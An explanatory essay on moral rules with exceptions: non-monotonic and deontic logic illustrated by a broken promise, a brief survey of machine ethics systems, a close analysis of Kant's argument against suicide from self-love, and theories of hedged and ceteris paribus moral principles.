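# Moral rules with exceptions: non-monotonic reasoning and whether machines can be given it

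## What it means for a moral rule to have exceptions

Most moral rules people live by, such as "keep your promises" or "do not lie", hold in general but have exceptions. Nearly everyone accepts that a person may break a small promise to save a life, but hardly anyone concludes that promises are not binding. Philosophers call such a rule *defeasible*, meaning that it generally supports a conclusion but can fail to do so in a particular case without being false. Deductive logic does not allow for such rules, because a single counterexample refutes a general statement. Around 1980, artificial intelligence researchers began to publish non-monotonic logics, in which a conclusion that follows from some facts may no longer follow when more facts are added. Philosophers and legal theorists have since used these logics to study rules whose exceptions nobody has managed to list in full.

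### A promise and an injured stranger

Nora has promised to meet her friend Paul at five, just for coffee. On the way she finds a stranger lying injured by the road, with nobody else in sight. If she stays to help, she will miss Paul. In *The Right and the Good*, the philosopher W. D. Ross (1930) described almost the same situation and had no doubt that he would be justified in breaking the promise.

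Suppose that Nora's rule is a strict universal statement: for every act x, if a person has promised to do x, that person ought to do x. In symbols,

∀x (Promised(x) → Ought(x)).

Let m be the act of meeting Paul. Nora has promised m, so the universal statement implies Ought(m). But she ought to stay with the stranger and cannot do both, so Ought(m) is false. The universal statement is therefore false, even though thousands of ordinary promises fit it.

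A defender of the strict rule can insist that Nora ought to walk on. Ross read Kant as holding this view, on which duties such as keeping promises allow no exception for relieving distress. The defender can also add "unless someone on the way needs help" to the rule. But the amended rule requires another exception if the stranger already has a doctor with him, and that exception requires its own if the doctor needs another pair of hands. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* gives a similar series for killing, in which the rule against killing has an exception for self-defence, and the amended rule has another for cases where the person attacked overreacts. The defender can't keep both the strict rule and the verdict that Nora ought to help the stranger. The two are inconsistent, and in classical logic every statement follows from inconsistent premises, including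 the statement that Nora ought to rob him.

In a weaker form, the rule is that a person who has promised to do x *normally* ought to do x. Nora may then draw the conclusion as long as nothing she knows blocks it. Logicians write this as a default rule. Her reasoning then goes through three stages.

1. At half past four she knows only that she promised. She concludes that she ought to go to the café.
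2. At twenty to five she also knows that a stranger lies injured and alone. She withdraws her conclusion and now thinks that she ought to stay.
3. At ten to five an ambulance arrives and its crew takes over. She concludes once more that she ought to go to the café.

Nora never takes back a premise. She did promise, the stranger is still injured when the ambulance comes, and she believes in the rule about promises throughout. She only adds facts, yet she draws the conclusion, withdraws it, and then draws it again.

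Aristotle meant something like this weaker form when he said that generalizations in ethics hold only "for the most part". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016), he also thought it a mistake to seek more exactness in ethics than the subject has. Nora's rule would not fit a statistical reading of his phrase. In a besieged city, most promises to meet for coffee might be overridden by something more urgent, and people there would still be bound by their word. Ordinary generalizations about kinds are similar. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* gives the example of "Birds fly", which could remain true even if a freak accident left every surviving bird unable to fly.

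### Monotonic and non-monotonic inference

Classical logic cannot reproduce Nora's three stages because it has a property called monotonicity, or monotony:

If A follows from a set of premises P, then A follows from every set that contains P.

In deductive logic, adding premises can add conclusions but never remove them. In symbols, if P ⊢ A and P ⊆ Q, then Q ⊢ A. A follows deductively from a set of premises P when no possible situation makes everything in P true and A false. Any situation that makes everything in Q true also makes everything in P true, so it cannot make A false.

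Under a non-monotonic inference relation, adding a premise can remove a conclusion. Suppose p stands for "Nora promised", m for "Nora does what she promised", i for "a stranger lies injured and alone when she passes", and a for "an ambulance crew then takes over". The rules themselves are assumed throughout and not listed as premises. Ought(m) follows from {p}, does not follow from {p, i}, and follows again from {p, i, a}.

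In non-monotonic reasoning, true premises make a conclusion reasonable but don't guarantee that it is true. This kind of reasoning also requires more checking. Once a mathematician has a valid proof, she can ignore whatever else she knows, but when Nora finds that her promise supports going to the café, she must also check that nothing else she knows defeats that support.

Most logicians in the field still accept a weaker principle called cautious monotony, which says that if A and B both follow from P, then A still follows when B is added to the premises. Suppose Nora infers from her promise both that she ought to go and that Paul will be waiting. If she then adds "Paul will be waiting" to her premises, she should still be able to conclude that she ought to go. A stronger principle, rational monotony, is in dispute. It says that a conclusion still follows when a premise is added, unless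 the negation of that premise already followed from the original ones. Under this principle, Nora can lose her conclusion on finding the stranger only if her premises had supported, by default, the belief that she would find nobody in that state. People setting out for a café may in fact reason this way. But the philosopher Robert Stalnaker produced a counterexample to the principle, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-monotonic Logic* (2001) concludes that it does not suit every application.

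### Two kinds of defeater

A fact that blocks a defeasible conclusion is a *defeater*. *Defeasible Reasoning*, by the philosopher John Pollock, distinguishes two kinds. In its example, someone who has seen only white swans infers that all swans are white. Herbert, an ornithologist, reports that some are not. His report is a *rebutting* defeater, a reason to deny the conclusion. Then Simon, whom everyone trusts, warns that Herbert is incompetent. Simon's warning is an *undercutting* defeater, which removes the support for a conclusion without supporting the opposite. It is a reason to stop relying on Herbert's report, but not a reason to think that all swans are white, since even an incompetent man may be right about swans.

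The stranger's injury is a rebutting defeater because it gives Nora a reason to stay, and hence a reason to deny that she ought to go to the café. If there were no stranger and Paul telephoned to release her from her promise, his call would be an undercutting defeater. It would give her no reason against going, and she might still go, but her promise would no longer be a ground for thinking that she must.

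The ambulance also undercuts an argument, in this case the one for staying. The injury is as bad as it was, but it no longer gives Nora a reason to stay because a crew is treating it. Pollock's account of how defeat spreads explains why her first conclusion, that she should go to the café, returns. On that account, an argument stands if no standing argument defeats it. Nothing defeats the argument from the ambulance, so it stands and defeats the argument for staying. The argument for going to the café then has no standing argument against it, so it stands again.

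The middle stage is harder than it looks because each reason rebuts the other. The injury is a reason against going, but the promise is equally a reason against staying. Pollock considers two reliable people who come in from outdoors, one reporting rain and the other denying it, and he advises forming no belief about the weather. If Nora treated her two reasons that way, she would have no view about what to do. Many systems break such ties by specificity, preferring the rule with the narrower condition. Penguins are birds, so "penguins do not fly" beats "birds fly". Specificity can't rank Nora's reasons, because a promise is not a kind of injury and an injury is not a kind of promise. She needs the further judgment that a stranger's injury outweighs a coffee. Ross calls such a judgment a "considered opinion", which no one can derive from the general principles of duty. Any formal system that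 reaches the right answer at this stage must get the ranking of the two reasons from somewhere outside the two rules.

### Exception, outweighing, inapplicability, violation

Paul may sit alone at the café for several quite different reasons, and everyday talk of "breaking the rule" runs them together.

If Nora only said that she might drop by and never promised to, the rule about promises *does not apply*, because it covers only people who have promised. Her case is therefore not a counterexample even to the strict universal version of the rule.

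An *exception* is a case, like Nora's, that the rule's general wording covers but in which the rule does not settle what ought to be done. This can happen when another rule *outweighs* the first, as with the stranger. An outweighed duty still has some force. Ross called it a prima facie duty, a consideration that makes an act one's duty unless a weightier one opposes it. He observed that a person who rightly breaks a promise to relieve distress still feels compunction, though not shame or repentance, and still owes the other party some amends. Nora should therefore apologise to Paul and offer him another afternoon.

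The promise can also lose its force entirely. If Paul releases Nora from it, she owes him no apology. The Internet Encyclopedia's example is a bluffing game whose rules permit the contestants to lie to one another. A player seems to have a duty not to lie but has none, and so owes no amends for bluffing. Whether anything is still owed afterwards is therefore a fair test of whether a duty has been outweighed or has lapsed. Pollock's subject is belief, where no such debt remains when better evidence overturns a report like Herbert's. In ethics, a rebutting defeater removes the verdict that Nora ought to go, but leaves a reason that still has consequences.

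A *violation* is a case in which the duty remains in force and the person breaks it. If no stranger lies by the road, and Nora sits down in the sun and forgets about Paul, the rule still determines what she should do, and she has done wrong. An observer who recorded only that she failed to arrive could not distinguish this case from the others.

### Writing "it ought to be that"

Logicians who study obligation express these distinctions in symbols, writing O(A) for "it ought to be that A" and O(B/A) for "it ought to be that B, if A". Nora's rule, applied to her promise, becomes O(m/p), where m means that she meets Paul and p means that she has promised to. One of the central problems of deontic logic, the logic of obligation, permission and prohibition, is which facts can be added to the condition after the stroke without cancelling the obligation. O(m/p) should imply that Nora ought to meet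 Paul if she has promised and it is Tuesday, but not that she ought to meet him if she has promised and a stranger lies injured in front of her.

Parent (2026), in *Defeasible Conditional Obligation in a Two-tiered Preference-based Semantics*, illustrates the problem with the philosopher John Horty's example about table manners. The example has three rules: one ought not to eat with one's fingers, one ought to put one's napkin on one's lap, and, if served asparagus, one ought to eat it with one's fingers. Being served asparagus should suspend the first rule but not the second. A logic that keeps every rule in force when conditions are added forbids eating with one's fingers even when asparagus is served, while a logic that never carries a rule over to more specific conditions can't conclude that the napkin rule still applies.

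The traditional semantics can also wrongly prohibit the circumstances that create an exception. It ranks possible situations from better to worse and counts O(B/A) as true when B holds in all the best situations in which A holds. Suppose one ought not to eat with one's fingers, but ought to when served asparagus. Then nobody eats with their fingers in the best situations overall, but everybody does in the best situations with asparagus. It follows that the best situations contain no asparagus, so one ought not to be served any. Parent calls this the fallacy of the prohibited exception. It would have been hard to notice in Nora's case, where the corresponding result, that no stranger ought to be lying injured by the road, sounds true. To fix the problem, Parent ranks situations both by how good they are and by how normal they are, so that an unusual circumstance need not count as a bad one.

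Violations cause the opposite trouble, because a logic may treat them as exceptions. Parent recalls a regulation for holiday cottages under which there should be no fence, and any fence there is should be white. If an existing fence counts as an exception, the ban on fences disappears as soon as someone breaks it, and the logic can't record the offence. Similarly, Nora's failure to appear should leave her duty to Paul intact, whereas the stranger's injury should lift it, at least in the final verdict on what she should do. Yet both enter the logic as further facts added to the premises. *Cancelling and overshadowing* (van der Torre and Tan, 1995) therefore distinguishes two kinds of defeasibility. In one, another conditional obligation cancels the first, and in the other, a violation merely overshadows it.

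### Whether a machine can reason this way

Computer scientists met the same difficulty before they became interested in morals. In the 1960s John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes, two founders of artificial intelligence, wanted programs to reason about the results of actions, and found that no list of preconditions could cover everything that might make an action fail. A program had to assume that an action would succeed once a few essential conditions were met, and drop that assumption when told of an obstacle. By the early 1980s several formal systems could do this. A program can easily handle the bookkeeping of withdrawing a conclusion when the stranger appears and restoring it when the ambulance comes.

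Systems that rank situations are good at representing violations, and systems that work from an explicit list of norms are good at representing exceptions. Horty described combining the two as an open problem in 2014, and Parent was still working on it in 2026. Meanwhile, programmers have built or specified moral reasoners. Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020), in *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, found 49 papers describing 48 such systems. In some, the designers write a moral theory into the program; in others, the program learns from data; and the rest combine the two methods. Designers who write the rules must supply the exceptions and their weights by hand. A program that learns from examples may fail to find the exceptions, because an exception and a violation can look exactly alike in the data.

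## Kant's argument against suicide from self-love

In a few lines of *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), the German philosopher Immanuel Kant argued that a person who ends his life out of self-love acts against a duty, and that this duty allows no exception for what the person wants. He tried to derive the duty from a generalization about human feeling, that self-love serves to further life. Like Nora's rule about promises, that generalization seems to hold on the whole but sometimes fail.

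### Maxims and the universal-law test

Kant judges an action by its *maxim*, the principle on which the person acts. A maxim states an action, its purpose and often its circumstances. Millgram (2003), in *Does the Categorical Imperative Give Rise to a Contradiction in the Will?*, writes its general form as "In circumstances C, to do A, because P". Mandle (2023), in *Maxims*, argues that a maxim must also include what the person finds valuable in the action or its purpose. Kant's example is a shopkeeper who charges everyone the same fair price, even a child he could easily cheat. He may do so to protect his reputation or because he thinks honesty requires it. His customers could not tell which, but the maxims differ, and Kant finds a good will only in the shopkeeper who acts from honesty.

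Kant's supreme principle of morality, the categorical imperative, allows a person to act only on a maxim that he can at the same time will as a universal law. Kant soon restates the principle with "law of nature" in place of "law", and he uses this version in his examples. *Positive duties, maxim realism and the deliberative field* (2017) explains the difference: perfectly rational agents would follow a universal law without exception, while the members of a system of nature follow its laws by necessity. To apply the universal-law test, a person

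1. states the maxim;
2. imagines a world in which everyone in the circumstances it describes acts on it, as reliably as dropped stones fall;
3. checks whether he can will that world and at the same time will to act on the maxim himself.

Suppose a man needs money and considers borrowing it with a promise to repay that he knows he can't keep. If everyone in need made such promises, nobody would believe them, so he cannot will both the general practice and his own successful use of it. Kant holds that one cannot even think of this maxim as a universal law without contradiction, which commentators call a *contradiction in conception*. Other maxims produce only a *contradiction in the will*. A world in which nobody helps anybody is conceivable, but Kant argues that a person with plans of his own cannot will it, because he will need help at some point.

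### The argument step by step

In the suicide example, a man driven to despair by his troubles, but still able to reason, wonders whether taking his own life would violate a duty to himself. His maxim is to shorten his life, out of self-love, when living longer threatens more ill than it promises pleasure. McCarty (2017), in *About the Groundwork*, divides this maxim into the circumstances (the man's bleak prospects), the action (shortening his life) and the purpose (happiness, in the limited sense of avoiding suffering that no later happiness would make up for). Kant's argument, at 4:421–422 (volume and page of the Prussian Academy edition, the standard way to cite Kant), runs roughly as follows.

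1. A person may act on a maxim only if he can will it as a universal law of nature.
2. If the man's maxim were a law of nature, self-love would lead everyone with such prospects to end their life.
3. The function of self-love is to further life.
4. If a law of nature made a feeling destroy life, although the function of that same feeling is to further life, that nature would contradict itself and could not exist.
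5. So the man's maxim cannot be a law of nature (from 2, 3 and 4).
6. Nobody can will as a law of nature something that cannot be one.
7. So nobody may act on the man's maxim (from 1, 5 and 6).

Kant puts steps 3 and 4 into a single sentence and treats the contradiction as easy to see, but few readers have seen it. According to McCarty, hardly anyone now thinks the argument works. Step 3 is the critical premise, because without it the world described in step 2 would be sad but not impossible.

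### What kind of generalization the premise is

Step 3 could be a strict law, a statistical regularity or a claim about natural function.

As a strict law, it means that self-love never moves anyone to end their life. Write I(x,t) for "at time t, person x expects more ill than pleasure from living on", and D(x,t) for "at time t, self-love moves x to end x's life". The strict law then implies

∀x∀t ¬D(x,t),

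and the man's maxim, as a law of nature, is

∀x∀t (I(x,t) → D(x,t)).

Together these imply that nobody ever has such bleak prospects, but the man in the example does, so the strict reading yields a logical contradiction. But the strict law is false, since self-love sometimes leads people to end their lives. Kant has to grant this, because otherwise nobody could act on the maxim he wants to forbid.

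If step 3 is read as a statistical regularity, it means that self-love leads most people to look after themselves most of the time. This is true even though some people commit suicide. It is also consistent with the universalized maxim, as long as most people expect more pleasure than ill. If a catastrophe ruined most people's prospects, the statistic would change, but the result would still count as a nature.

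The text favours the reading on which step 3 is about natural function. Kant's German word is *Bestimmung*, which English translators of this sentence have rendered as "vocation", "destination" and "special office", all words for what a thing is there to do. A claim about a thing's function can remain true when the thing fails. The immune system serves to protect the body, even though it attacks the body in people with autoimmune diseases. Read this way, step 3 can be true even though self-love sometimes leads people to end their lives. However, this is because step 3 is a defeasible principle, which does not strictly contradict a counterexample. "Self-love furthers life" and "self-love ends life when the prospects are bad enough" can both be true, just as "birds fly" and "penguins do not fly" can.

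Kant had thought about causal laws that fail in particular cases. Mandle cites Kant's example of a ship that the current drives downstream. A strong enough wind or a dropped anchor would stop the ship even though the current still flowed. One can then either give up the law about floating objects or add a *ceteris paribus* ("other things being equal") clause to it. On Mandle's account, Kant holds that anyone who adds the clause should then look for a more comprehensive law that explains the limit. Such a law is easy to suggest for self-love, and the standard objection to Kant's argument is based on it.

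### One feeling with opposite effects

Under the suggested law, self-love moves people towards the most agreeable life they can get. It leads them to prolong life when they expect it to go well, and may lead them to shorten it when they expect more ill than pleasure. Fear makes a deer run in one situation and stand still in another, and nobody finds a contradiction in that. McCarty credits the philosopher Bruce Aune with suggesting that a rational person's self-love might aim at the most satisfying span of life. Dowie (2022), in *Suicide and Homicide*, makes a similar point about the instinct for self-preservation, which may give a person in lasting pain an impulse to end the suffering. Dowie takes Kant to claim that universalizing the maxim would mean performing both P and not-P. But that would be a contradiction only if P and not-P had to occur in the same circumstances, and the condition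 in the man's maxim means that they occur in different ones.

A defender of Kant can reply that nature in this argument is a *teleological* system, one in which things exist for purposes. Earlier in the *Groundwork* (4:395), Kant assumes that any organ in a living being is the one best adapted to its purpose. Korsgaard (1985), in *Kant's Formula of Universal Law*, shows how this principle can fill the gap between steps 3 and 4. A well-designed system can contain a single suicide as a malfunction. But if the man's maxim were a law of nature, the malfunction would be a law, so self-love would no longer be the instinct best adapted to preserving life, which would violate the principle.

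McCarty adds, in reply to Aune, that Kant also argues at 4:395 that nature cannot have given human beings practical reason in order to make them happy, because instinct would have done that better. A nature that made happiness the condition for staying alive would therefore fit badly with the creatures it had produced. This helps Kant less than it seems to, because happiness may still be the purpose of self-love, which is a feeling, even if it is not the purpose of reason. The principle of best adaptation is also weaker than Kant needs, since the best available instrument may fail regularly in certain conditions. Kant would have to show that some other feeling could have protected life in those conditions without protecting it less well elsewhere.

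Korsgaard herself objects that the man in the example has no stake in the system. A person who makes a false promise needs other people to trust promises, because he is about to use one. But the man in despair doesn't plan to use his instinct for self-preservation. He can accept a nature in which it works badly, or one that has neither the instinct nor its purpose. To rule this out, Kant would have to assume that it is better for people to go on living, which the man doubts. Stapleford (2007), in *On the Contradiction in Conception Test of the Categorical Imperative*, replies that Korsgaard has misunderstood how Kant uses teleology to rule out immoral maxims. Even if Stapleford is right, the argument still needs a premise about what self-love is for, and the man can question that premise without contradicting himself.

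### Logical, teleological and practical contradiction

Korsgaard uses the suicide example as one test of three interpretations of what Kant means by "contradiction". On the *logical* reading, the action becomes inconceivable when everyone acts on the maxim. On the *teleological* reading, the maxim conflicts with a system of natural purposes. On the *practical* reading, which she defends, the person's purpose would fail in a world where everyone pursued it by the same means.

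For the false promise, the three readings give nearly the same result. If everyone in need lied, promises of repayment would disappear (logical), promising would no longer serve its purpose of creating trust (teleological), and the liar would not get his money (practical). The results differ for killing, because people can destroy the practice of promising by abusing it, while killing depends only on the laws of nature and remains possible however many people kill. A world in which everyone with bleak prospects ends their life is conceivable, so the man's maxim involves no contradiction on the logical reading.

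The practical reading can produce a contradiction for some killings. Korsgaard imagines someone who considers murdering a rival to get a job. If everyone did this, the murderer would become the next victim and could not keep the job. Security is part of what he wants, so his purpose fails. But the man in despair wants release from misery, and he would get it no matter how many other people did the same. Korsgaard concedes that her reading can't produce a contradiction here, and it has the same problem with killing for revenge.

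Only the teleological reading gives Kant the verdict he wants, and only if one accepts the premise about function. Korsgaard considers the suicide example the best evidence that Kant sometimes had natural purposes in mind. She notes that H. J. Paton, the best-known defender of a teleological reading, considered the example the best evidence that Kant meant ordinary causal laws, and also thought it a bad example. Millgram sets out the test as Korsgaard and other followers of John Rawls understand it, but replaces the suicide example with an argument against violence.

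Kant also argues against suicide from the principle that one must never treat humanity, in oneself or in anyone else, merely as a means. He thinks a person who ends his life to escape suffering treats himself merely as a means to a tolerable condition. Korsgaard finds that this principle handles such cases without difficulty. The prohibition may therefore stand even if the argument from self-love fails.

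### Exceptions to the generalization and exceptions to the duty

Exceptions can enter Kant's reasoning in the factual generalization about self-love or in the duty he derives from it. A generalization with exceptions can justify a rule without them. For example, a legislature may forbid all drivers to drink because alcohol slows most people's reactions, and a driver whose reactions stay quick after drinking still breaks the law. Kant, however, derives the duty from a contradiction, not from the good results of a strict rule. Only a generalization without exceptions would give a strict contradiction, and that generalization is false.

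The false-promise example has the same weak point. Millgram observes that airlines routinely publish schedules they know they cannot keep, and passengers go on believing them. A Kantian can read "nobody would believe such promises" as a factual claim and revise the moral conclusions when it proves false, or read it as a claim about how rational people ought to respond to a practice of lying. Millgram considers the second reading closer to Kant's spirit. That reading does not help with suicide, because the premise becomes "self-love ought to further life, even when life promises more ill than pleasure," which is already most of what Kant set out to prove.

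Kant is far less tolerant of exceptions to the duty itself. In a note at 4:421 he defines a *perfect duty* as one that permits no exception in favour of inclination, meaning what a person happens to want. He counts the duties not to make false promises and not to commit suicide as perfect, and the duties to help others and to develop one's talents as *imperfect*. At 4:424 he links a contradiction in conception with strict duty and a contradiction in the will with wider, meritorious duty. A person with an imperfect duty to help others may choose whom to help and when, since nobody can help everyone. Someone who gives to a hospital this year and not to a school has therefore made no exception to the duty. Kant later wrote, at 6:390, that a wide duty allows a person only to limit one maxim of duty by another, as when love of one's parents limits love of one's neighbours in general.

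The note on perfect duty excludes exceptions in favour of inclination but does not mention exceptions for the sake of another duty. Dowie nevertheless takes perfect duties to allow no exceptions at all, and Kant's refusal to permit a lie even to a murderer at the door supports that view. Millgram applies the exceptionless prohibition only to acting on a particular *maxim*, which leaves open whether the same outward act may be permissible on a different one.

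At 4:424, Kant explains what is wrong with making an exception of oneself. Someone who breaks a duty, he says, does not really will that his maxim should become a universal law. He wills that its opposite should remain the law for everyone, but allows himself an exception, perhaps just this once. This turns the universality of the principle into mere generality. The false promiser, for example, wants people in general to keep their promises, since he could not borrow otherwise, but he wants the rule not to hold in his own case, and he describes his violation to himself as an exception.

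Nora, by contrast, breaks her promise because a stranger needs urgent help, not because she is Nora or would enjoy a walk, and she would accept that anyone in her position should do the same. It seems that she could amend her maxim to "keep promises, except when a stranger would otherwise go without urgent help." But Piper (2012), in *Kant's Self-Legislation Procedure Reconsidered*, reports Millgram's objection that the amended maxim must itself pass the test, and that universalizing an exception often defeats the point of the original rule. If a college excuses every promising student from attending classes, rather than just one, the other students adjust their plans too, and standards fall. A general clause such as "except in unusual cases" doesn't help either, because nobody can picture a world in which everyone follows a rule of unknown content.

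Millgram goes further and argues that people could hardly carry out their plans unless others sometimes made exceptions for them. For example, a guard in Milan refused to let him use a permit-only car park for even a few minutes to unload luggage. If people need such exceptions as much as they need help, they cannot will a world in which everyone acts only on exceptionless maxims, and Kant's test fails by its own standard. Piper answers that this argument is self-defeating, but also concludes that Kant fails to derive particular duties from the universal law.

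### Curtius, the king, the mad dog and inoculation

In the *Doctrine of Virtue*, part of *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), Kant again condemned suicide, then listed "casuistical questions" (6:423–424), hard cases that he left unanswered. He asked whether Curtius, a Roman of legend, committed self-murder when he plunged into a chasm to save his country. He also asked whether a great king, whom editors identify as Frederick II of Prussia, was guilty of a criminal intention because he carried poison into war so that no captor could force him to accept terms that would harm his state. The other cases were whether a man bitten by a mad dog did wrong by killing himself for fear of harming others in his madness, and whether a person may choose to be inoculated against smallpox, which in Kant's day meant risking death from the disease to be safe from it.

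None of these people acts on the maxim of the *Groundwork*. Curtius acts for his country, the king for his state and the bitten man for the people around him, and none of them is weighing how much pleasure life still offers. The person who seeks inoculation acts from self-love, but he wants to live, and Kant thinks self-love is for preserving life. If the duty is only "do not shorten your life out of self-love when it promises more ill than pleasure", it does not apply to these cases, so they are not exceptions to it. Dowie overlooks this when objecting that Kant's argument would forbid firefighters to risk their lives. A firefighter who enters a burning house for the sake of the people inside does not act from self-love. A mountaineer who risks his life for the pleasure of climbing would be a better example for the objection.

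Kant's remark about the king suggests that he, too, looked for the answer in the maxim. He says we can suppose the king wanted to protect his state, without having to suspect mere pride. The outward act is the same with either motive, as it was with the shopkeeper.

But Kant's prohibition is wider than the maxim of the *Groundwork*. Edwards, in *Kant On Suicide*, quotes him as saying that suicide is "in no circumstances permissible". Dowie recounts that Kant's lectures on ethics discussed Cato, the Roman statesman who killed himself so that Caesar could not capture him. Kant felt sympathy for Cato but said that it would have been nobler to hold firm under any torture Caesar might inflict. Cato was not simply comparing future pleasures and pains, so an honourable purpose is evidently not enough to exempt a suicide from the rule. If the rule is "do not kill yourself", it covers Curtius and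 the bitten man, and would cover the king if he took the poison. Kant leaves open whether the rule settles what they ought to do, so under this wording they are at least candidates for genuine exceptions. Inoculation is not a candidate, because risking one's life is different from taking it.

The bitten man is the hardest of these cases because he has a duty not to harm others as well as a duty to himself. Dowie reports that Kant suggested in the lectures that such a man should look for a cure or for permanent restraint. If restraint would protect everyone, the man's reason for ending his life no longer applies, just as Nora's reason for staying no longer applied once the ambulance came. Interpreters disagree about what follows when neither is possible. Dennis Cooley has argued that suicide may then be permissible or even obligatory on Kant's principles. Michael Cholbi disputes Cooley's argument,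 but allows on other grounds that a Kantian could permit some suicides.

Sorting these cases by maxim also requires knowing what the maxim was. Mandle points out that, for Kant, nobody observes a maxim directly, and even the most careful self-examination cannot rule out a hidden motive of self-love. The king may have carried his poison for the sake of the state or out of pride, and on Kant's view even he could not have been certain which.

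## Why a counterexample need not refute a moral principle

Kant's premise about self-love could remain true despite a counterexample only as a claim about what self-love is for. "Lying is wrong" also seems to remain true despite counterexamples, and philosophers disagree about what it would have to mean for that to be so. Their accounts give similar results for a lie that saves a life, but different results for lies that seem to have nothing wrong with them at all, such as those people tell in games of bluff.

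### A lie at the card table

Suppose that Nora and Paul spend their postponed afternoon playing cards. In their game, a player lays a card face down and announces what it is, and the other player may accept the announcement or challenge it. Nora lays down a four and says that it is a queen. She believes that this is false and she wants Paul to believe it, so she seems to have lied. Hardly anyone would think that she has done wrong. If "lying is wrong" is the strict universal statement

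∀x (Lie(x) → Wrong(x)),

her bluff refutes it.

The bluff is a harder case than the broken promise, because Nora owes Paul no apology for it. In *A Theory of Hedged Moral Principles*, Väyrynen distinguishes *overall* principles, on which lying is wrong all things considered, from *contributory* principles, on which the fact that an act is a lie counts against it but other facts may count for more. Someone who tells a white lie to boost a friend's confidence may think that something counts against the lie but that it is still the right thing to say. That lie is a counterexample only to the overall principle. But Väyrynen also discusses the board game Diplomacy, which is no fun unless the players lie constantly. If nothing counts against those lies, the contributory principle has exceptions too.

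One could rescue the strict rule by denying that a bluff is a lie. Levine mentions a medieval distinction between *mendacium*, a mendacious untruth, and *falsiloquium*, a blameless misleading statement. If Nora's bluff is a falsiloquium, the rule against mendacium does not apply to it. But we then need a way to tell the two apart. If the test is whether the speaker is to blame, the rule amounts to the claim that blameworthy untruths are blameworthy.

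### Adding "unless"

Another way to keep a universal rule is to treat "lying is wrong" as short for a longer rule, which might say that lying is wrong unless it is a move in a game, or a killer is asking where his victim is, and so on. The longer rule is true if every lie that falls under none of these exceptions is wrong. Nora's bluff doesn't refute it, because the bluff is a move in a game. Anyone who knows that an act is a lie and that no exception applies can also deduce from the rule that the act is wrong, and no further fact can overturn that conclusion.

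Listing every exception to a moral principle is hard. Cullity and Holton (2002), in *Particularism and Moral Theory*, give the example of enjoyment. The fact that I would enjoy something is usually a reason for me to do it, but not if my enjoyment would be sadistic. Excluding sadistic enjoyment isn't enough, because some people enjoy seeing harm but feel no malice, and others enjoy destruction that harms nobody. The only short way to cover all such cases seems to be to use an evaluative term, so that the reason becomes "I would innocuously enjoy it". A rule against lying would similarly become "lying is wrong unless the lie is innocent", which helps only people who can already tell which lies are innocent.

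According to Cullity and Holton, the philosopher Roger Crisp thinks that wrong lies are wrong because they are dishonest, and that some lies are not dishonest. On this view, a better candidate is "Dishonesty counts against an act", which may well have no exceptions. But to apply it to her announcement, Nora must first decide whether a bluff is dishonest, and she would decide that on much the same grounds as whether it is wrong.

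Väyrynen points out that a bare list of innocent lies, even a complete one, doesn't explain why those lies are innocent. Someone who had memorised part of the list wouldn't know how to judge a new kind of case, because the cases they had learned might be a poor sample of the rest. And if we can explain why each item belongs on the list, we can use the explanation instead. The philosophers Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge are more hopeful, and think that people with good moral judgment have internalised a finite and manageable set of principles with no open-ended hedges.

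### Ross's universal duty and variable verdict

Ross held that we always have a prima facie duty not to lie. Every lie has something against it in so far as it is a lie, but whether it is wrong overall depends on everything else about it, so Ross did not need a list of exceptions. He apologised for the phrase "prima facie" because it suggests a first impression that may turn out to be mistaken, whereas he meant an objective fact about one element of a situation. *Prima Facie Obligations, Ceteris Paribus Laws in Moral Theory* (Pietroski 1993) quotes his comparison with physical forces. Gravitation tends to move a body in a particular direction, but the body's actual movement depends on all the forces acting on it.

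Ross's principle is true if being a lie always counts against an act. A lie that saves a life doesn't refute it, just as a rising balloon doesn't refute the law of gravitation. The principle lets us deduce "this has something against it" from "this is a lie", and that inference is monotonic because nothing we learn later can remove the consideration. But no rule takes us from that to "this is wrong". To take that step, Ross relies on the same kind of considered opinion that Nora needed at the roadside.

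The bluff does not fit this account well. If there is something wrong with bluffing that the pleasure of the game must outweigh, then bluffing in a boring game is morally worse than bluffing in an exciting one. And a player with two equally good moves, one a true announcement and the other a false one, would have a moral reason to choose the true one. Neither consequence is believable. A follower of Ross could reply that the universal duty is not to betray trust, and that a bluff betrays none. That may be right, but then the basic principle no longer forbids lying as such. Cases like this give much of the appeal to Jonathan Dancy's holism, on which a feature that is a reason in one context may be no reason in another.

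### Laws that hold other things being equal

Pietroski develops Ross's comparison with forces into a theory of moral laws. In his example, Morty, like Nora, has a friend waiting at the station and comes across an injured child on the way. For Pietroski, "agents ought to keep their promises" is a law that holds *ceteris paribus*, or other things being equal, like most laws outside basic physics. For example, Darwin's principle of natural selection implies that a useful heritable trait will spread through a population. The trait may not spread if its gene tends to be inherited along with the gene for a very harmful trait, or if lightning happens to strike more of the animals that have it. Biologists still keep the principle because they can identify what interfered.

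The phrase "other things being equal" is open to the objection that it makes a principle trivial. "Lying is wrong, other things being equal" may mean only that lying is wrong except when it is not. In symbols, that is

∀x (Lie(x) → (Wrong(x) ∨ ¬Wrong(x))),

which is a truth of logic and excludes nothing. "Lying is admirable except when it is not" is equally true. Väyrynen makes a similar complaint about the formula "a lie is always a reason against an act, unless something prevents it from being one". Everybody can accept this in advance, and it gives no help in recognising the exceptional cases.

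Pietroski answers that a ceteris paribus clause is a promissory note. Whoever asserts the law is committed to there being an explanation for each exception, and the explanation must cite some further factor. Applied to lying and slightly simplified, his truth condition is as follows:

"Lying is wrong, ceteris paribus" is true if and only if, for every lie, either it is wrong or some factor other than its being a lie explains why it is not wrong.

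A moral law against lying that allows exceptions would still be false if a lie were innocent and no further factor explained why. Any factor cited to explain an exception should also have effects elsewhere, so that people can check for it independently. For example, when Uranus did not follow the orbit that Newtonian mechanics predicted, astronomers suggested that an unknown planet was pulling on it, then looked in the right place and found Neptune.

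In the card game, the further factor is the agreement between the players. This agreement also explains why Paul has no complaint when he turns over the four. We can also test where it stops applying. Suppose Nora tells Paul that someone is breaking into his car, so that she can look at his cards while he runs to the window. The agreement does not cover that lie, and the lie is wrong.

Inferences from such laws are non-monotonic. Pietroski adds that one cannot simply join the conclusions of two such laws. Other things being equal, Morty ought to be at the station, and other things being equal, he ought to help the child. It does not follow that, other things being equal, he ought to do both. Similarly, a ball pushed equally hard from the north and from the south does not tend to move in both directions at once.

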